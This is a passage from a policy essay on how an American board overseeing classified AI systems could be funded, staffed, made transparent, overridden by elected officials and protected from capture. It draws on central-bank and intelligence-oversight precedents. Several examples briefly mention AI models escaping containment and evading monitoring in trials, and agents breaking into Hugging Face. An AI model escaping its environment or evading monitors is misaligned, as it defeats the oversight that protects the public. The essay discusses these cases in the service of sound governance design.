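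The bureau's later experience shows that this protection can fail. In February 2025 its acting director, whom President Trump had appointed, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July Congress cut the limit on what the bureau could draw by almost half. In November the administration argued that the bureau could draw nothing while the Federal Reserve was making losses, though a judge disagreed. A permanent income protects an agency from Congress's annual bargaining, but its director can still decline to collect the money. The law should make the payment automatic and set a minimum.

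The third method is a levy on industry. National banks already fund the federal office that supervises them, and reactor owners pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs. The danger is that the overseer comes to depend on the companies it oversees. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this risk to that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated. It would give industry funders no influence over what counts as safe, and would spend their money on shared testing equipment. It would also tie companies' multiyear funding to access to their models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

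Those rating agencies had to compete for customers, however. A compulsory levy removes that pressure because a developer cannot take its business elsewhere. Thomas's proposed levy on computing providers would further weaken the financial link to developers, because the providers would pass the cost on to all their customers. The levy would be a percentage of spending on computing, with a minimum and maximum set by law.

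Oversight of classified systems would extend to government agencies, which would pay such a levy only indirectly. Congress could instead direct a fixed share of every agency's spending on covered AI systems to the board. The board's income would then rise with its workload, but agencies would have a reason to record AI spending under another name.

### A rough staffing budget

Suppose the board must examine 40 systems a year, and each examination takes three senior engineers six weeks, which fits the 45-day limit in the sample mandate. That adds up to 720 engineer-weeks a year, or 16 engineers working 45 weeks each. Four more engineers serving as residents bring the total to 20. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. The other figures in the table are assumptions.

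| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 senior engineers | $1 million each | $20 million |
| 40 other staff, such as analysts, lawyers and security officers | $250,000 each, with benefits | $10 million |
| Computing power | Assumed | $10 million |
| Secure premises and equipment | Assumed | $5 million |
| Total | | $45 million |

The Commerce Department's testing centre receives $10 million a year, which would pay for only half of the engineers. The whole estimate is four and a half times that budget, but only a little over half of what Britain spends on its equivalent. Computing is the least certain item, since a thorough search for hidden abilities in a large model could quickly use up $10 million.

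The ordinary civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000. At that rate the 20 engineers would cost $4 million and the total would fall to $29 million. But if the lower pay left half the posts empty, the board could examine only about half of the systems. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million, which is one of his reasons for preferring a private body.

Several measures could narrow the pay gap, though not close it. Congress already lets financial regulators pay more than most agencies. The board could also buy expertise from a research organisation such as RAND, which does classified work and sets its own salaries. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests offering scholarships in exchange for public service, as intelligence agencies already do to compete with private employers. Some people will also accept less for work they think is important. Britain's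 AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on public salaries, and an American board could let such researchers see every important secret system in the country, which no developer can do.

If Congress funded the board by charging agencies 1% of their spending on covered AI systems, the charge would cover the $45 million once that spending reached $4.5 billion a year. The charge might raise much less in the first years, when the board would already need its engineers and secure building, so Congress would have to guarantee the minimum from general funds.

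## Deciding what to publish when the subject is secret

The board's engineers would learn many things that they could not repeat outside a secure room, but the board could still publish much of its work without helping an enemy. If it published nothing, outsiders would lack the public record they need to judge it.

### Four things a board can disclose

Suppose the board refuses to let an agency deploy a model on a military network. It could disclose any of the following:

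- The *rules* are the thresholds and procedures that the board applies. The rule here is that no agency may deploy a model that can leave its assigned computers.
- The *decision* is the outcome and the votes. The board refused, by four votes to one.
- The *reasons* connect the rule to the decision. The model got out in 3 of 50 trials, and the agency's monitoring missed two of the escapes.
- The *underlying facts* include how the model got out, the logs of the trials and the layout of the network.

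The facts of a case would be useful to an enemy and should stay secret. The board's reasons are partly sensitive, because the number of missed escapes reveals how weak the monitoring is, but the board could still say that the monitoring was inadequate. Publishing the rule it applied would reveal almost nothing. Publishing the decision is harmless unless it exposes a secret programme or shows that a defence is missing, and the board can usually prevent that by using a case number instead of a name and waiting a few months.

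### The Federal Reserve's schedule

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, publishes records of each meeting in stages. On the day of the decision it issues a short statement that gives the rate and each member's vote. Three weeks later it releases minutes, which summarise the arguments but attribute them to "some participants" or "a few participants" instead of naming anyone. After five years it releases nearly complete transcripts.

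The later stages reveal disagreement that the statement leaves out. The committee's statements usually sound unanimous, but the economist Gorodnichenko reports that its debates rarely are. Based on the transcripts, he attributes members' disagreements mainly to different beliefs about how monetary policy affects the economy, not to disputes over the data. Members of an AI board could similarly agree on a test score but disagree about whether the test predicts what a model will do in the field, and publishing only their vote would hide that disagreement.

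The Fed used to be much more secretive. Until February 1994, it did not announce its interest-rate decisions on the day it made them, so traders had to infer them from its market trades. Its members did not know that transcripts of their meetings existed, and if they had known, the Fed might never have published them.

### The transcripts nobody knew about

Fed staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and later recorded over the tapes. They also kept typed transcripts in the archives. In 1993 Representative Henry Gonzalez, angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to financial markets, pressed it to disclose more. Most members learned of the transcripts only in a conference call on 15 October. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had told Congress that if members expected publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".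 But the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members assumed that future ones would be released too.

Economists could therefore compare how the same people talked when they thought their words were private and when they expected the public to read them. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied how often members disagreed with the chairman. Nearly all formal votes were unanimous or close to it, so Meade had instead read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded 1,205 preferences, noting whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a lower or higher one. Members voiced less dissent once they expected the public to read their words.

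The economy also changed between the two periods, which weakens a before-and-after comparison. The early years included a recession and the later ones were calmer, so members may have had less to argue about.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to separate the effect of publication from everything else that changed. They used software to sort the committee's statements into 40 topics, and focused on the four years before and after November 1993 and the 19 members serving at the time. They also divided each meeting into two parts. In the first, members present prepared assessments of the economy. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal, with less chance to prepare.

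The meetings became more scripted after the change. In the prepared part, each member used about 11 numbers per meeting, up from about seven, and spoke roughly 10% more words, although the evidence for the extra words is weaker. In the policy discussion, members also spoke at greater length but made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions.

Even these changes could have had other causes. The Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections, and economics was becoming more technical. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members are still building their reputations, so publication should affect them more, whereas a change in editing or in economics should affect everyone equally. For example, if newer members' use of numbers had risen by five per meeting and experienced members' by two, the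 researchers would attribute only the difference of three to publication.

By this stricter test, newer members did prepare better. They quoted more figures and covered a wider range of topics in their assessments. But in the policy discussion they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues also measured how far each member's choice of topics influenced what other members talked about later. Newer members became more influential, especially with Greenspan. This suggests that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, but it does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

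Transcripts can also push the real argument into private conversations before the meeting. Greenspan used to visit the other governors in their offices beforehand to explain which way he was leaning. These visits probably did not cause the 1993 results, because those results were stronger among the regional Fed presidents, who worked outside Washington.

### Sealing transcripts for decades

An AI board's transcripts could stay secret for much longer than five years. American agencies must generally declassify historical records after 25 years, but exemptions keep many secret for longer. A researcher who joined the board at 45 would be at least 70 when the public read what she had said. She would probably speak more freely than a Fed governor, but publication so far off would give her little reason to prepare.

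If agency officials attended the meetings, they would still hear her objections at once, and some of them might influence her clearance or her next job. Sealing the transcript would keep it only from outsiders, who might admire a well-argued dissent. She could then still feel pressure to conform but lose the incentive to prepare. The Fed studies cannot test this, but they show that reputation affects how experts behave even when publication is delayed by five years.

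Each member could write and sign a finding before the meeting. The board would send these findings to Congress with the vote and publish an edited version within months, but it would exclude agency officials from the discussion and keep the transcript sealed for years. Members would then have a reason to prepare, and could still change their minds or ask a naive question without embarrassment. If the technical specialists served shorter terms than their colleagues, they would benefit most, because they would often be the newest members, and newcomers reacted most strongly in 1993.

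If the board publishes how each member voted, a president could dismiss those who voted against him. The European Central Bank does not publish how its members vote, partly to protect them from pressure by their home governments. But an American president could easily learn how members of an executive-branch board had voted, so withholding the names would mainly keep them from people who might defend a dissenter.

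### What secret programmes already publish

Surveillance agencies have more experience than most at publishing material about secret work. Before 2013, Americans did not know that the surveillance court had accepted the broad reading of "relevant" behind the telephone records programme. That reading was a legal rule, so publishing it would not have identified any target. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the director of national intelligence to review each of the court's opinions that contains a significant interpretation of law, and to release as much of it as practicable. The director may withhold an opinion for national security reasons, but must then publish a summary of the interpretation. In 2024 Congress limited each review to 180 days.

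Some of the released opinions embarrassed the government. One from October 2018 revealed that the FBI had searched its Section 702 data using more than 70,000 identifiers, such as email addresses, linked to people with access to its buildings and systems. Another, from April 2022, described a search covering 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The public versions left out the candidate's name and many operational details. They appeared about 12 and 13 months after the court issued the opinions, so the public learned of the violations while Congress could still act on them.

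Annual statistics show the scale of a programme but little about individual cases. The intelligence director's figures show that the number of foreigners targeted under Section 702 rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024, but not how many Americans' messages the agencies incidentally collected.

Counts can also mislead when the things counted differ greatly in size. In April 2013 the Justice Department reported that it had made 212 applications for business records the previous year. The public learned two months later that a handful of these were for the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. A count of approved AI systems would have the same flaw if one system translated documents for a single office and another guided drones for an entire fleet. The board should also publish a rough measure of how widely agencies use each type of system.

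Overseers can explain much more in an unclassified summary if the agency under review does not control it. In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published about 500 pages summarising its report on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The committee concluded that the interrogations had been more brutal than the CIA had told policymakers, and that the agency had exaggerated their results. The full report, of about 6,700 pages, stayed classified. The White House let the CIA lead the review of what to remove from the summary, and the dispute over those deletions took up much of the eight months between the committee's vote to release the summary and its publication.

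Other overseers publish their conclusions and put the evidence in a classified annex or a separate secret report. In February 2022 the CIA released recommendations from the privacy board's staff about one of the agency's bulk collection programmes. The release did not disclose what kind of data the CIA held, but it showed that analysts did not have to record why they were searching for information about an American. That fact was more useful to an outsider judging the safeguards than the kind of data would have been.

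Delaying a report can do as much damage as deleting parts of it. The British prime minister, Boris Johnson, received a parliamentary committee's report on Russian interference in October 2019 but did not clear it for publication until after the general election in December. It appeared the following July, once Parliament had formed a new committee. British law has a useful safeguard against silent deletions from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's annual report. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages but must tell Parliament whether he has removed anything.

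### The dispute over the American framework

The voluntary American framework for reviewing AI models before their release is less open than Section 702 surveillance, even though the president's June 2026 order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted this distinction. A White House official conceded that the material was unclassified but said this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it. Even the companies that took part had to rely on memory because officials did not let them photograph or scan the final version, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

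The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The group's *Complaint* (2026) requests the framework's text, its participants and the criteria for access to models, but expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The government first responded with 132 pages that had almost everything of substance blacked out, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it withheld another set of 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

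Some of the legal grounds for withholding the framework are odd. The government cited an exemption for classified information less than three months after an official had called the framework unclassified. It also cited an exemption for internal deliberations, but the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use that exemption to hide the "working law" they apply. Officials have already influenced when companies released their models, which would weaken an argument that the framework is not law because it is voluntary.

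The results are also secret. Within about a week of the June order, officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in TMD's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* that the public could not judge whether the benchmarks were good or even relevant. Hickok (2026) says in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order gives the Government Accountability Office no role.

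The secrecy might also harm the industry the administration wants to promote. Five Democratic senators argued in August that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if they could not predict when Washington might cut off an American one. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Gillibrand, Schiff and colleagues, 2026), they asked for an unclassified account of the standards and the appeals process, with a classified annex if necessary.

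The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that some tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The argument is sound for the tests themselves. Even Hickok, a critic, accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

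Details that are harmless separately can also be revealing in combination. If the board examined 40 systems a year for ten agencies and published monthly results for each agency, most entries would be zero or one. A foreign analyst who already knew about a project could tell when the board had refused it. Quarterly totals for the whole government would average ten cases and reveal much less.

De Mooy would let officials classify technical findings but not "the existence, duration, or outcome" of a review. This rule seems right for models headed for public release, but it goes too far for some military systems, where an enemy could learn something just from the existence of a review.

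Even technical detail is sometimes safe to publish. About six weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack. METR published its own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Both described how real safeguards failed. Once staff have fixed a weakness exposed by a test, the board should ask whether the reason for secrecy still holds.

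### A disclosure schedule

Agencies should not make the final decision on what the board publishes, because officials tend to classify too much. The Freedom of the Press Foundation cites an estimate that the government overclassifies 75% to 90% of its documents. Nobody can measure that share precisely, but an interagency panel that hears appeals against secrecy decisions has released at least some additional material from most of the documents it has ruled on.

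The board should write its reports for the public from the start and put secret details in an annex. An agency could ask it to delay a passage for 90 days. To extend the delay, the agency head would have to sign a request and send the reasons to Congress, and the published report would mark where text was missing. De Mooy suggests that the law should require notice to an inspector general or Congress if the government fails to report at all, and that repeated lapses should force Congress to decide whether to renew the scheme.

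A president could still claim the final say over classified information. Since 1976 the Senate has had a procedure for voting to publish such information over a president's objection, but has apparently never used it. Under the schedule below, a president who wanted to withhold something would at least have to do so openly. The periods are illustrative, and "committees" means the congressional committees responsible for intelligence and the armed forces.

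| Item | Who sees it | When | Who may delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, procedures and appeal rights | The public | Before they take effect | Nobody |
| Test questions and exact scoring methods | Cleared board staff, and the committees on request | While the test is in use | The board, which decides when a retired test is safe to publish |
| Outcome and named votes in each case | The committees, with the system's name | Within 7 days | Nobody |
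| The same, by case number | The public | Every quarter | The agency head, for 90 days at a time, with reasons to the committees |
| Members' signed findings and dissents | The committees in full | With the vote | Nobody |
| Edited findings and dissents | The public | Within 180 days | The agency head, for technical passages only, 90 days at a time |
| Totals of reviews, refusals, withdrawn applications and denied access requests | The public | Every January | Nobody |
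| Notice that elected officials have overridden the board | The committees at once, then the public | Within 30 days | The president, with written reasons to the committees |
| Test results and logs | The committees on request, then the public | Public review after 5 years | The director of national intelligence, one year at a time |
| Transcripts of the board's discussions | The committees, then the public | After 5 years and 15 years | The president, for named passages only |

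## Giving legislators an override they can use

The disclosure schedule includes a notice for when elected officials override the board, so the law must give them a way to override it. An override partly answers the democratic objection that voters cannot remove the experts. If the board blocks a system the country badly needs, elected officials can reverse the decision, and voters can hold them responsible for whether they do.

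An override may also protect the board. In *Executive Override of Central Banks*, Salib and Skinner (2020) compared Britain, where the Treasury has written powers to direct the central bank, with the United States, where no statute lets officials overrule the Federal Reserve on interest rates. Presidents have instead put informal pressure on its chairmen. Salib and Skinner suggest that a narrow power, checked by the legislature, could make a central bank more independent than no power at all. A government with a lawful way to win a dispute has less reason to look for a hidden one. But if officials could use the power whenever they liked, the board would be independent only when they agreed with it.

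### The Coyne affair

Canada's experience in the late 1950s shows what can happen without an override. James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, kept interest rates well above American ones while unemployment was high, and he publicly criticised the government's deficits. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, maintained that the Bank, not the government, was responsible for monetary policy. *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2008) explains that the law gave them no procedure for settling a disagreement.

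The government therefore tried to remove Coyne himself, citing a large increase in his pension. In June 1961 it introduced a one-sentence bill declaring his post vacant. The House of Commons, where the government had a huge majority, passed it on 7 July. Coyne (1961) complained that Fleming had kept him from testifying there. The Senate, which the opposition controlled, let him speak, and on 12 July its banking committee found no misconduct, according to *A History of the Canadian Dollar*. Coyne resigned within days.

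Siklos concludes that monetary policy was too tight for only about two quarters. Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, would not take the job until the government agreed to clarify who had the final say, and Parliament settled the question in law in 1967.

### Four override laws compared

Section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) lets the finance minister give the governor a written directive. It must be "in specific terms", so a minister cannot simply demand looser policy and leave the governor to take the blame for the details. Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025) write in *Don't Take It for Granted* that by convention a governor who received a directive would resign, though the statute does not require it. They want Parliament to have more oversight of directives, because a government could still abuse the power. *Central bank independence*, from the American free-market think tank R Street,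 reports that no minister has ever issued a directive.

Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* has the most elaborate procedure. The Treasurer and the bank's board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board writes a statement of its position, and the cabinet can then settle the policy by a formal order. The Treasurer must tell the board that the government "accepts responsibility" for the policy, and must give Parliament the order and a statement from each side. The board can therefore state its case in public, which Coyne could not do in the Commons.

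An official review in 2023 recommended abolishing this power. The Australian Citizens Party (2024), a minor party, questioned the plan and pointed out that no government had used the power in 72 years. The Australia Institute's *RBA Reform Bill* (2024) argued that the procedure leaves the bank independent and merely makes disputes transparent. Parliament reorganised the bank later that year but kept the power.

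New Zealand's 1989 law let ministers replace the central bank's goal of price stability with another economic objective for up to 12 months at a time. They then had 30 days to agree new targets with the governor, and the bank still chose the interest rate. A similar law for AI would let officials relax a published threshold for every developer, but not exempt one company's model. That would make favouritism harder, though a president who needed one particular system in a crisis would have to relax the threshold for all developers.

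Britain sets the strictest conditions. Under section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Treasury may direct monetary policy only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. Parliament did not define the phrase. During the debates, a minister doubted that Britain's forced exit from the European exchange-rate system in 1992 would have qualified, but thought something like the Gulf War might.

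| Law | Who acts | What becomes public | How long it lasts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, section 14 | Finance minister, with cabinet approval, after consulting the governor | The directive, immediately. Parliament also receives it within 15 days, or soon after it next sits | A period stated in the directive, with no maximum | None |
| Australia, section 11 | Cabinet, on the Treasurer's recommendation | The order and both sides' statements, within 15 sitting days | No fixed limit | None |
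| New Zealand, 1989 law, section 12 | Cabinet, on the finance minister's advice | The order, as soon as practicable | Up to 12 months, renewable | None |
| Britain, section 19 | Treasury, after consulting the governor | The order, which goes to Parliament | 28 days unless both Houses approve, and three months at most | None by 2020 |

No government has used any of these powers, so the record cannot show which wording works best or whether the powers have any effect. An unused override could have no influence, or both sides could be taking it into account in every dispute.

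### Putting a price on the override

The economist Susanne Lohmann showed in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) how an override can matter even when nobody uses it. In her version of Rogoff's model of a conservative central banker, elected officials can overrule the banker but incur a fixed penalty, c, for doing so. The penalty represents whatever makes an override painful, such as a row in parliament or a loss of trust in the government's later promises. The public forms its expectations, a shock hits the economy, the banker chooses a policy, and the officials then accept or override it.

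They override if:

L(board) − L(own) > c

L(board) is the officials' loss under the board's decision, and L(own) is their loss under the policy they would choose themselves.

Suppose c is 5 and L(own) is zero. If an AI board refuses a system and the officials lose 3 as a result, they would let the decision stand, because overriding it would replace a loss of 3 with a loss of 5. If the refusal makes them lose 8, perhaps because an attack is under way and the system could stop it, they would override it and be better off by 3.

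The board can do the same arithmetic. In Lohmann's model, the banker responds to a large shock by conceding just enough that an override is no longer worthwhile. An AI board might likewise approve the system for one network and for two weeks, reducing the officials' loss from 8 to 5. The override would then have changed the board's decision without being used.

Lohmann found that the best value of c lies between zero and infinity. It should be high enough to deter officials from relaxing a rule whenever they are tempted, but low enough to let them act when the stakes are exceptional. If c were zero, officials would always get their way and the problem of time inconsistency would return, while an infinite c would leave nobody able to correct an overcautious board in an emergency.

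A central banker can move an interest rate by a quarter of a point to avoid a fight, but it would be dangerous for an AI board to adjust its findings in the same way. Whether a model escaped from its test environment is a question of fact, and a board that softened such a finding to avoid an override would be misleading Congress. The law should therefore let officials override only the restriction that follows from a finding, and leave the finding on record.

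### Why secrecy makes overriding too cheap

Suppose that 4 of the 5 points in c come from public criticism and 1 comes from paperwork. If the override is secret, c falls to 1, and officials would override the refusal that loses them 3 points as well as the one that loses them 8. A board that foresaw this would give way in both cases until the officials' loss was only 1. It would lose most of its independence with no overrides on its record.

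Publishing the fact of an override would restore part of the political penalty for it. If it brought back half the public criticism, c would rise to 3, just enough to protect the decision whose burden on the officials is 3. The public would not know which system was involved, but opponents could ask why the president had overruled the board four times in a year. They could also ask their own party's members of the intelligence committees, who had read the file, whether they were satisfied.

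Britain has had an override since 1946, when Parliament let the Treasury direct the Bank of England "in the public interest" without having to publish its directions. The Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, expected most directions to be public but wanted to be able to keep one secret during a war or a serious international crisis. Salib and Skinner know of no government that has used this power, but point out that outsiders might not find out if one had. George Osborne, then Chancellor, said in 2011 that none of his predecessors had used it, but the public has to take his word for it.

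A vague power also invites demands for its use. In 1953 a member of Parliament wanted the Treasury to direct the Bank to issue banknotes with the Queen's portrait in time for her coronation. Such a power can also be too blunt for a real emergency. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, asked whether he could use the power to control the Bank's emergency lending. His officials told him it might be legally possible, but he feared a public row with the governor would be disastrous. In 2012 Parliament added a narrower power for crises that put public money at risk.

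New Zealand's current law offers a better way to handle content that has to stay secret. Under the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021*, the finance minister can direct the bank's foreign-exchange dealing and delay publishing the direction if publication would make it harder to carry out. The minister must reconsider the delay at least every 12 months. An American law could allow the same delay for the details of an AI override, with more frequent reviews, and still require prompt notice that an override had happened.

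Publicity deters overrides only if the public respects the overseer. *Treasurer must wield power, rein in the RBA*, an article in Pearls and Irritations, presumes that Australian treasurers avoid the formal override for fear of becoming more unpopular than the bank. A president might instead expect applause for overruling "bureaucrats" who were holding back American technology, in which case publicity would lower c, perhaps below zero. The law should therefore not rely on embarrassment alone to deter overrides.

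The same article describes an episode from 1960 in which the treasurer, Harold Holt, got his way with less difficulty. He refused to let the bank's governor raise interest rates. The bank considered invoking the formal dispute procedure but held back, and Holt accepted the increase later in the year. Officials will use whichever route is easiest for them. If dismissing an AI board's members were even slightly easier for a president than overriding the board, he would dismiss them. After the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, he probably could, at least if the board had power to approve or stop systems. In that case, making the override too hard to use would not protect anyone.

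### What Congress can do after Chadha

In all four central bank laws, ministers act first and parliament reviews what they have done. In the United States, the president commands the agencies whose systems the board would examine. Congress needs a share of the override power, because a president who held it alone could overrule the board's oversight of his own agencies.

Congress once had a simple override called the *legislative veto*. It could give officials a power but cancel particular uses of it by a vote of one or both houses, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended this practice in INS v. Chadha (1983). An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to remain in the country, and in 1975 the House of Representatives voted to reverse that decision. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that Congress can change a person's legal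 rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that the ruling doomed nearly 200 statutory provisions.

The Chadha ruling makes it very hard for Congress to undo something a president wants. The law on national emergencies originally let both houses end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. After the ruling, Congress had to replace that vote with a resolution he can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

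Congress could make the president's override expire, as Britain's does. It would end after a set number of days unless both houses passed a joint resolution extending it, which the president would willingly sign. A bare majority in either house could therefore stop the system by rejecting the extension. Under an open-ended override, opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. New Zealand's current law lets its parliament disallow an order outright, but an American version would be a legislative veto, which the Supreme Court has held unconstitutional.

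Under Chadha, Congress can also still require notice and a waiting period. It could require the president to send any non-urgent override order to the committees 30 days before it takes effect. The committees could not block the order by themselves, but they could hold hearings, question the board's members or begin drafting a law.

Congress should adapt the British 28-day limit by counting calendar days and providing for its own recall. Section 19 does not count days when either House is adjourned for more than four days, so a direction made just before a long recess can run for much longer than 28 days. An American president could time an override in the same way.

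### Can legislators oversee secret AI?

An expiry date does little good if the legislators who vote on an extension do not understand the system. Congress has built expertise on a secret technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, at most five of each nine from the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee had sole charge of bills on atomic energy and could send them to both houses, so agencies could not turn to a friendlier committee. Members who stayed for years learned the subject with help from staff who held security clearances. Under a 1954 law, agreements to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries had to be before the committee for 30 days before they could take effect.

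The committee's monopoly was also a weakness, because no other committee had the authority or knowledge to challenge its enthusiasm for nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, three years after splitting up the commission it oversaw, and divided its work among several committees. A joint committee on AI would need the same right to information, but other committees should be able to call the board's members as witnesses.

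The modern intelligence committees are a less encouraging precedent. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, blamed their poor record on weak incentives and a lack of expertise. Few voters choose a candidate for careful work on intelligence, and members can say little about what they have done. Committees on farming or banking hear constantly from organised groups that watch the agencies and complain when something goes wrong, but few such groups follow intelligence. House rules limited how long members could serve on its intelligence committee, so many had to leave once they had learned the job. Other committees controlled most of the intelligence budget, which weakened the intelligence committees' threats.

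AI differs in that voters use it themselves and read about its failures, so a legislator can gain attention by asking hard questions. The organised groups are also much stronger, but the richest of them represent companies that want to sell their systems. Legislators would hear about classified uses far more often from contractors with clearances than from critics, most of whom have none. The board could partly correct this imbalance by writing its signed findings in language that non-specialists can follow.

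Even a well-informed committee may be denied the information it needs. The law allows a president, in extraordinary circumstances, to brief only eight people on a covert operation: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. After 2001 President George W. Bush restricted briefings on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping to a similarly small group. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he could not share the matter with his staff. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without expert advice. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it after the programme became public in 2005.

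A senator briefed this way about an AI system would have the same difficulty. He might hear that the model had failed 3 of 50 containment trials and have nobody to ask whether that was alarming. Executive officials could later tell the public that Congress had known. If a president restricts a briefing on an AI override to eight members, each should be able to bring one cleared technical adviser and question the board in private.

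Since 2010 the president has also had to tell the other members of the intelligence committees that a restricted briefing on a covert operation has taken place and give them a general description. This requirement applies, within Congress, the principle of publishing the fact that something happened while protecting its content.

### What the 2026 bills would tell Congress

Congress has considered several proposals on advanced AI in 2026, but their reporting duties are narrower than a board would need. According to De Mooy, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. A decision to use a system despite a warning would not trigger a notice unless something then went wrong, and an incident on a classified military network might never be reported to the department.

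The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which was still a discussion draft in July, combines transparency requirements with independent audits and security testing of frontier models. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. These measures would produce more evidence that Congress could request, but they would not create a board whose refusal a president would have to override openly.

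De Mooy would add annual public statistics on the number, length and outcome of reviews, with unclassified summaries for Congress. If a review led to a restriction, the government would also have to announce it promptly and state the basis. The same duty should apply when officials lift a restriction against the board's advice. An illustrative clause, for a board with the power to refuse approval, might read:

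> The President may set aside a refusal by the Board for up to 60 days by signing an order that identifies the system, gives reasons and accepts responsibility for the system's use. The order shall not alter the Board's findings. Within 48 hours the President shall send the order, with the Board's reply, to the responsible committees of Congress. The Board shall publish the fact and date of the order within 30 days, unless the President gives the committees written reasons for delay. The order shall lapse after 60 days unless Congress extends it by joint resolution. Each House shall vote on such a resolution before the order lapses.

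The duty to vote is the least secure part, because each house can change its own procedures and its leaders may want to avoid a recorded vote on a secret weapon. If they avoided it, the order would lapse and the board's refusal would take effect again. A president who still wanted the system would then have to persuade Congress to act.

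## What the evidence on capture says, and which defences work

A developer, an agency or a president who can shape the board's decisions in advance does not need to override them. Critics often infer such capture from an approval they dislike, or from an official's later job with a company she regulated, but neither proves it. Some defences against capture have worked much better than others.

### A strict definition

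Capture occurs, according to Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, when an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, and does so on purpose. Anyone who alleges it should therefore:

1. say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could contradict;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
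3. show that the industry intended this, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Few accusations of capture are backed by adequate evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president that the new federal railway commission would grow more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter expected this to happen.

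Officials ordered the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports. Outsiders don't know why, so they can suspect capture but not prove it.

Outsiders could rarely meet this test for a board whose work is secret. A precise mandate would help them with the first requirement, and published thresholds and refusal totals would help with the second. A log of members' contacts with developers and officials would help with the third, at least for the congressional committees that could read it. Someone would still have to judge the evidence fairly, and an article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, notes that there are no agreed measures of capture and few qualified auditors who could apply such measures without bias.

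Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with the regulator abolished or replaced. A weakly captured AI board might still catch some dangerous systems, but the public might trust its approvals too much.

### Who might capture the board, and how

Carpenter and Moss write mainly about capture by industry, but they accept that other interests can capture a regulator. A board overseeing classified AI would have to guard against capture by three interests.

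- AI developers want quick approvals. A large developer may also welcome expensive tests that smaller rivals cannot afford.
- The security agencies that hold the secrets want to keep using systems they have come to rely on, and to keep failures quiet.
- The party in power wants good news, and may want the board to obstruct a company it dislikes.

The interests of the president and the agencies can conflict. For example, a president quarrelling with a developer might press the board to refuse a safe model that the agencies want.

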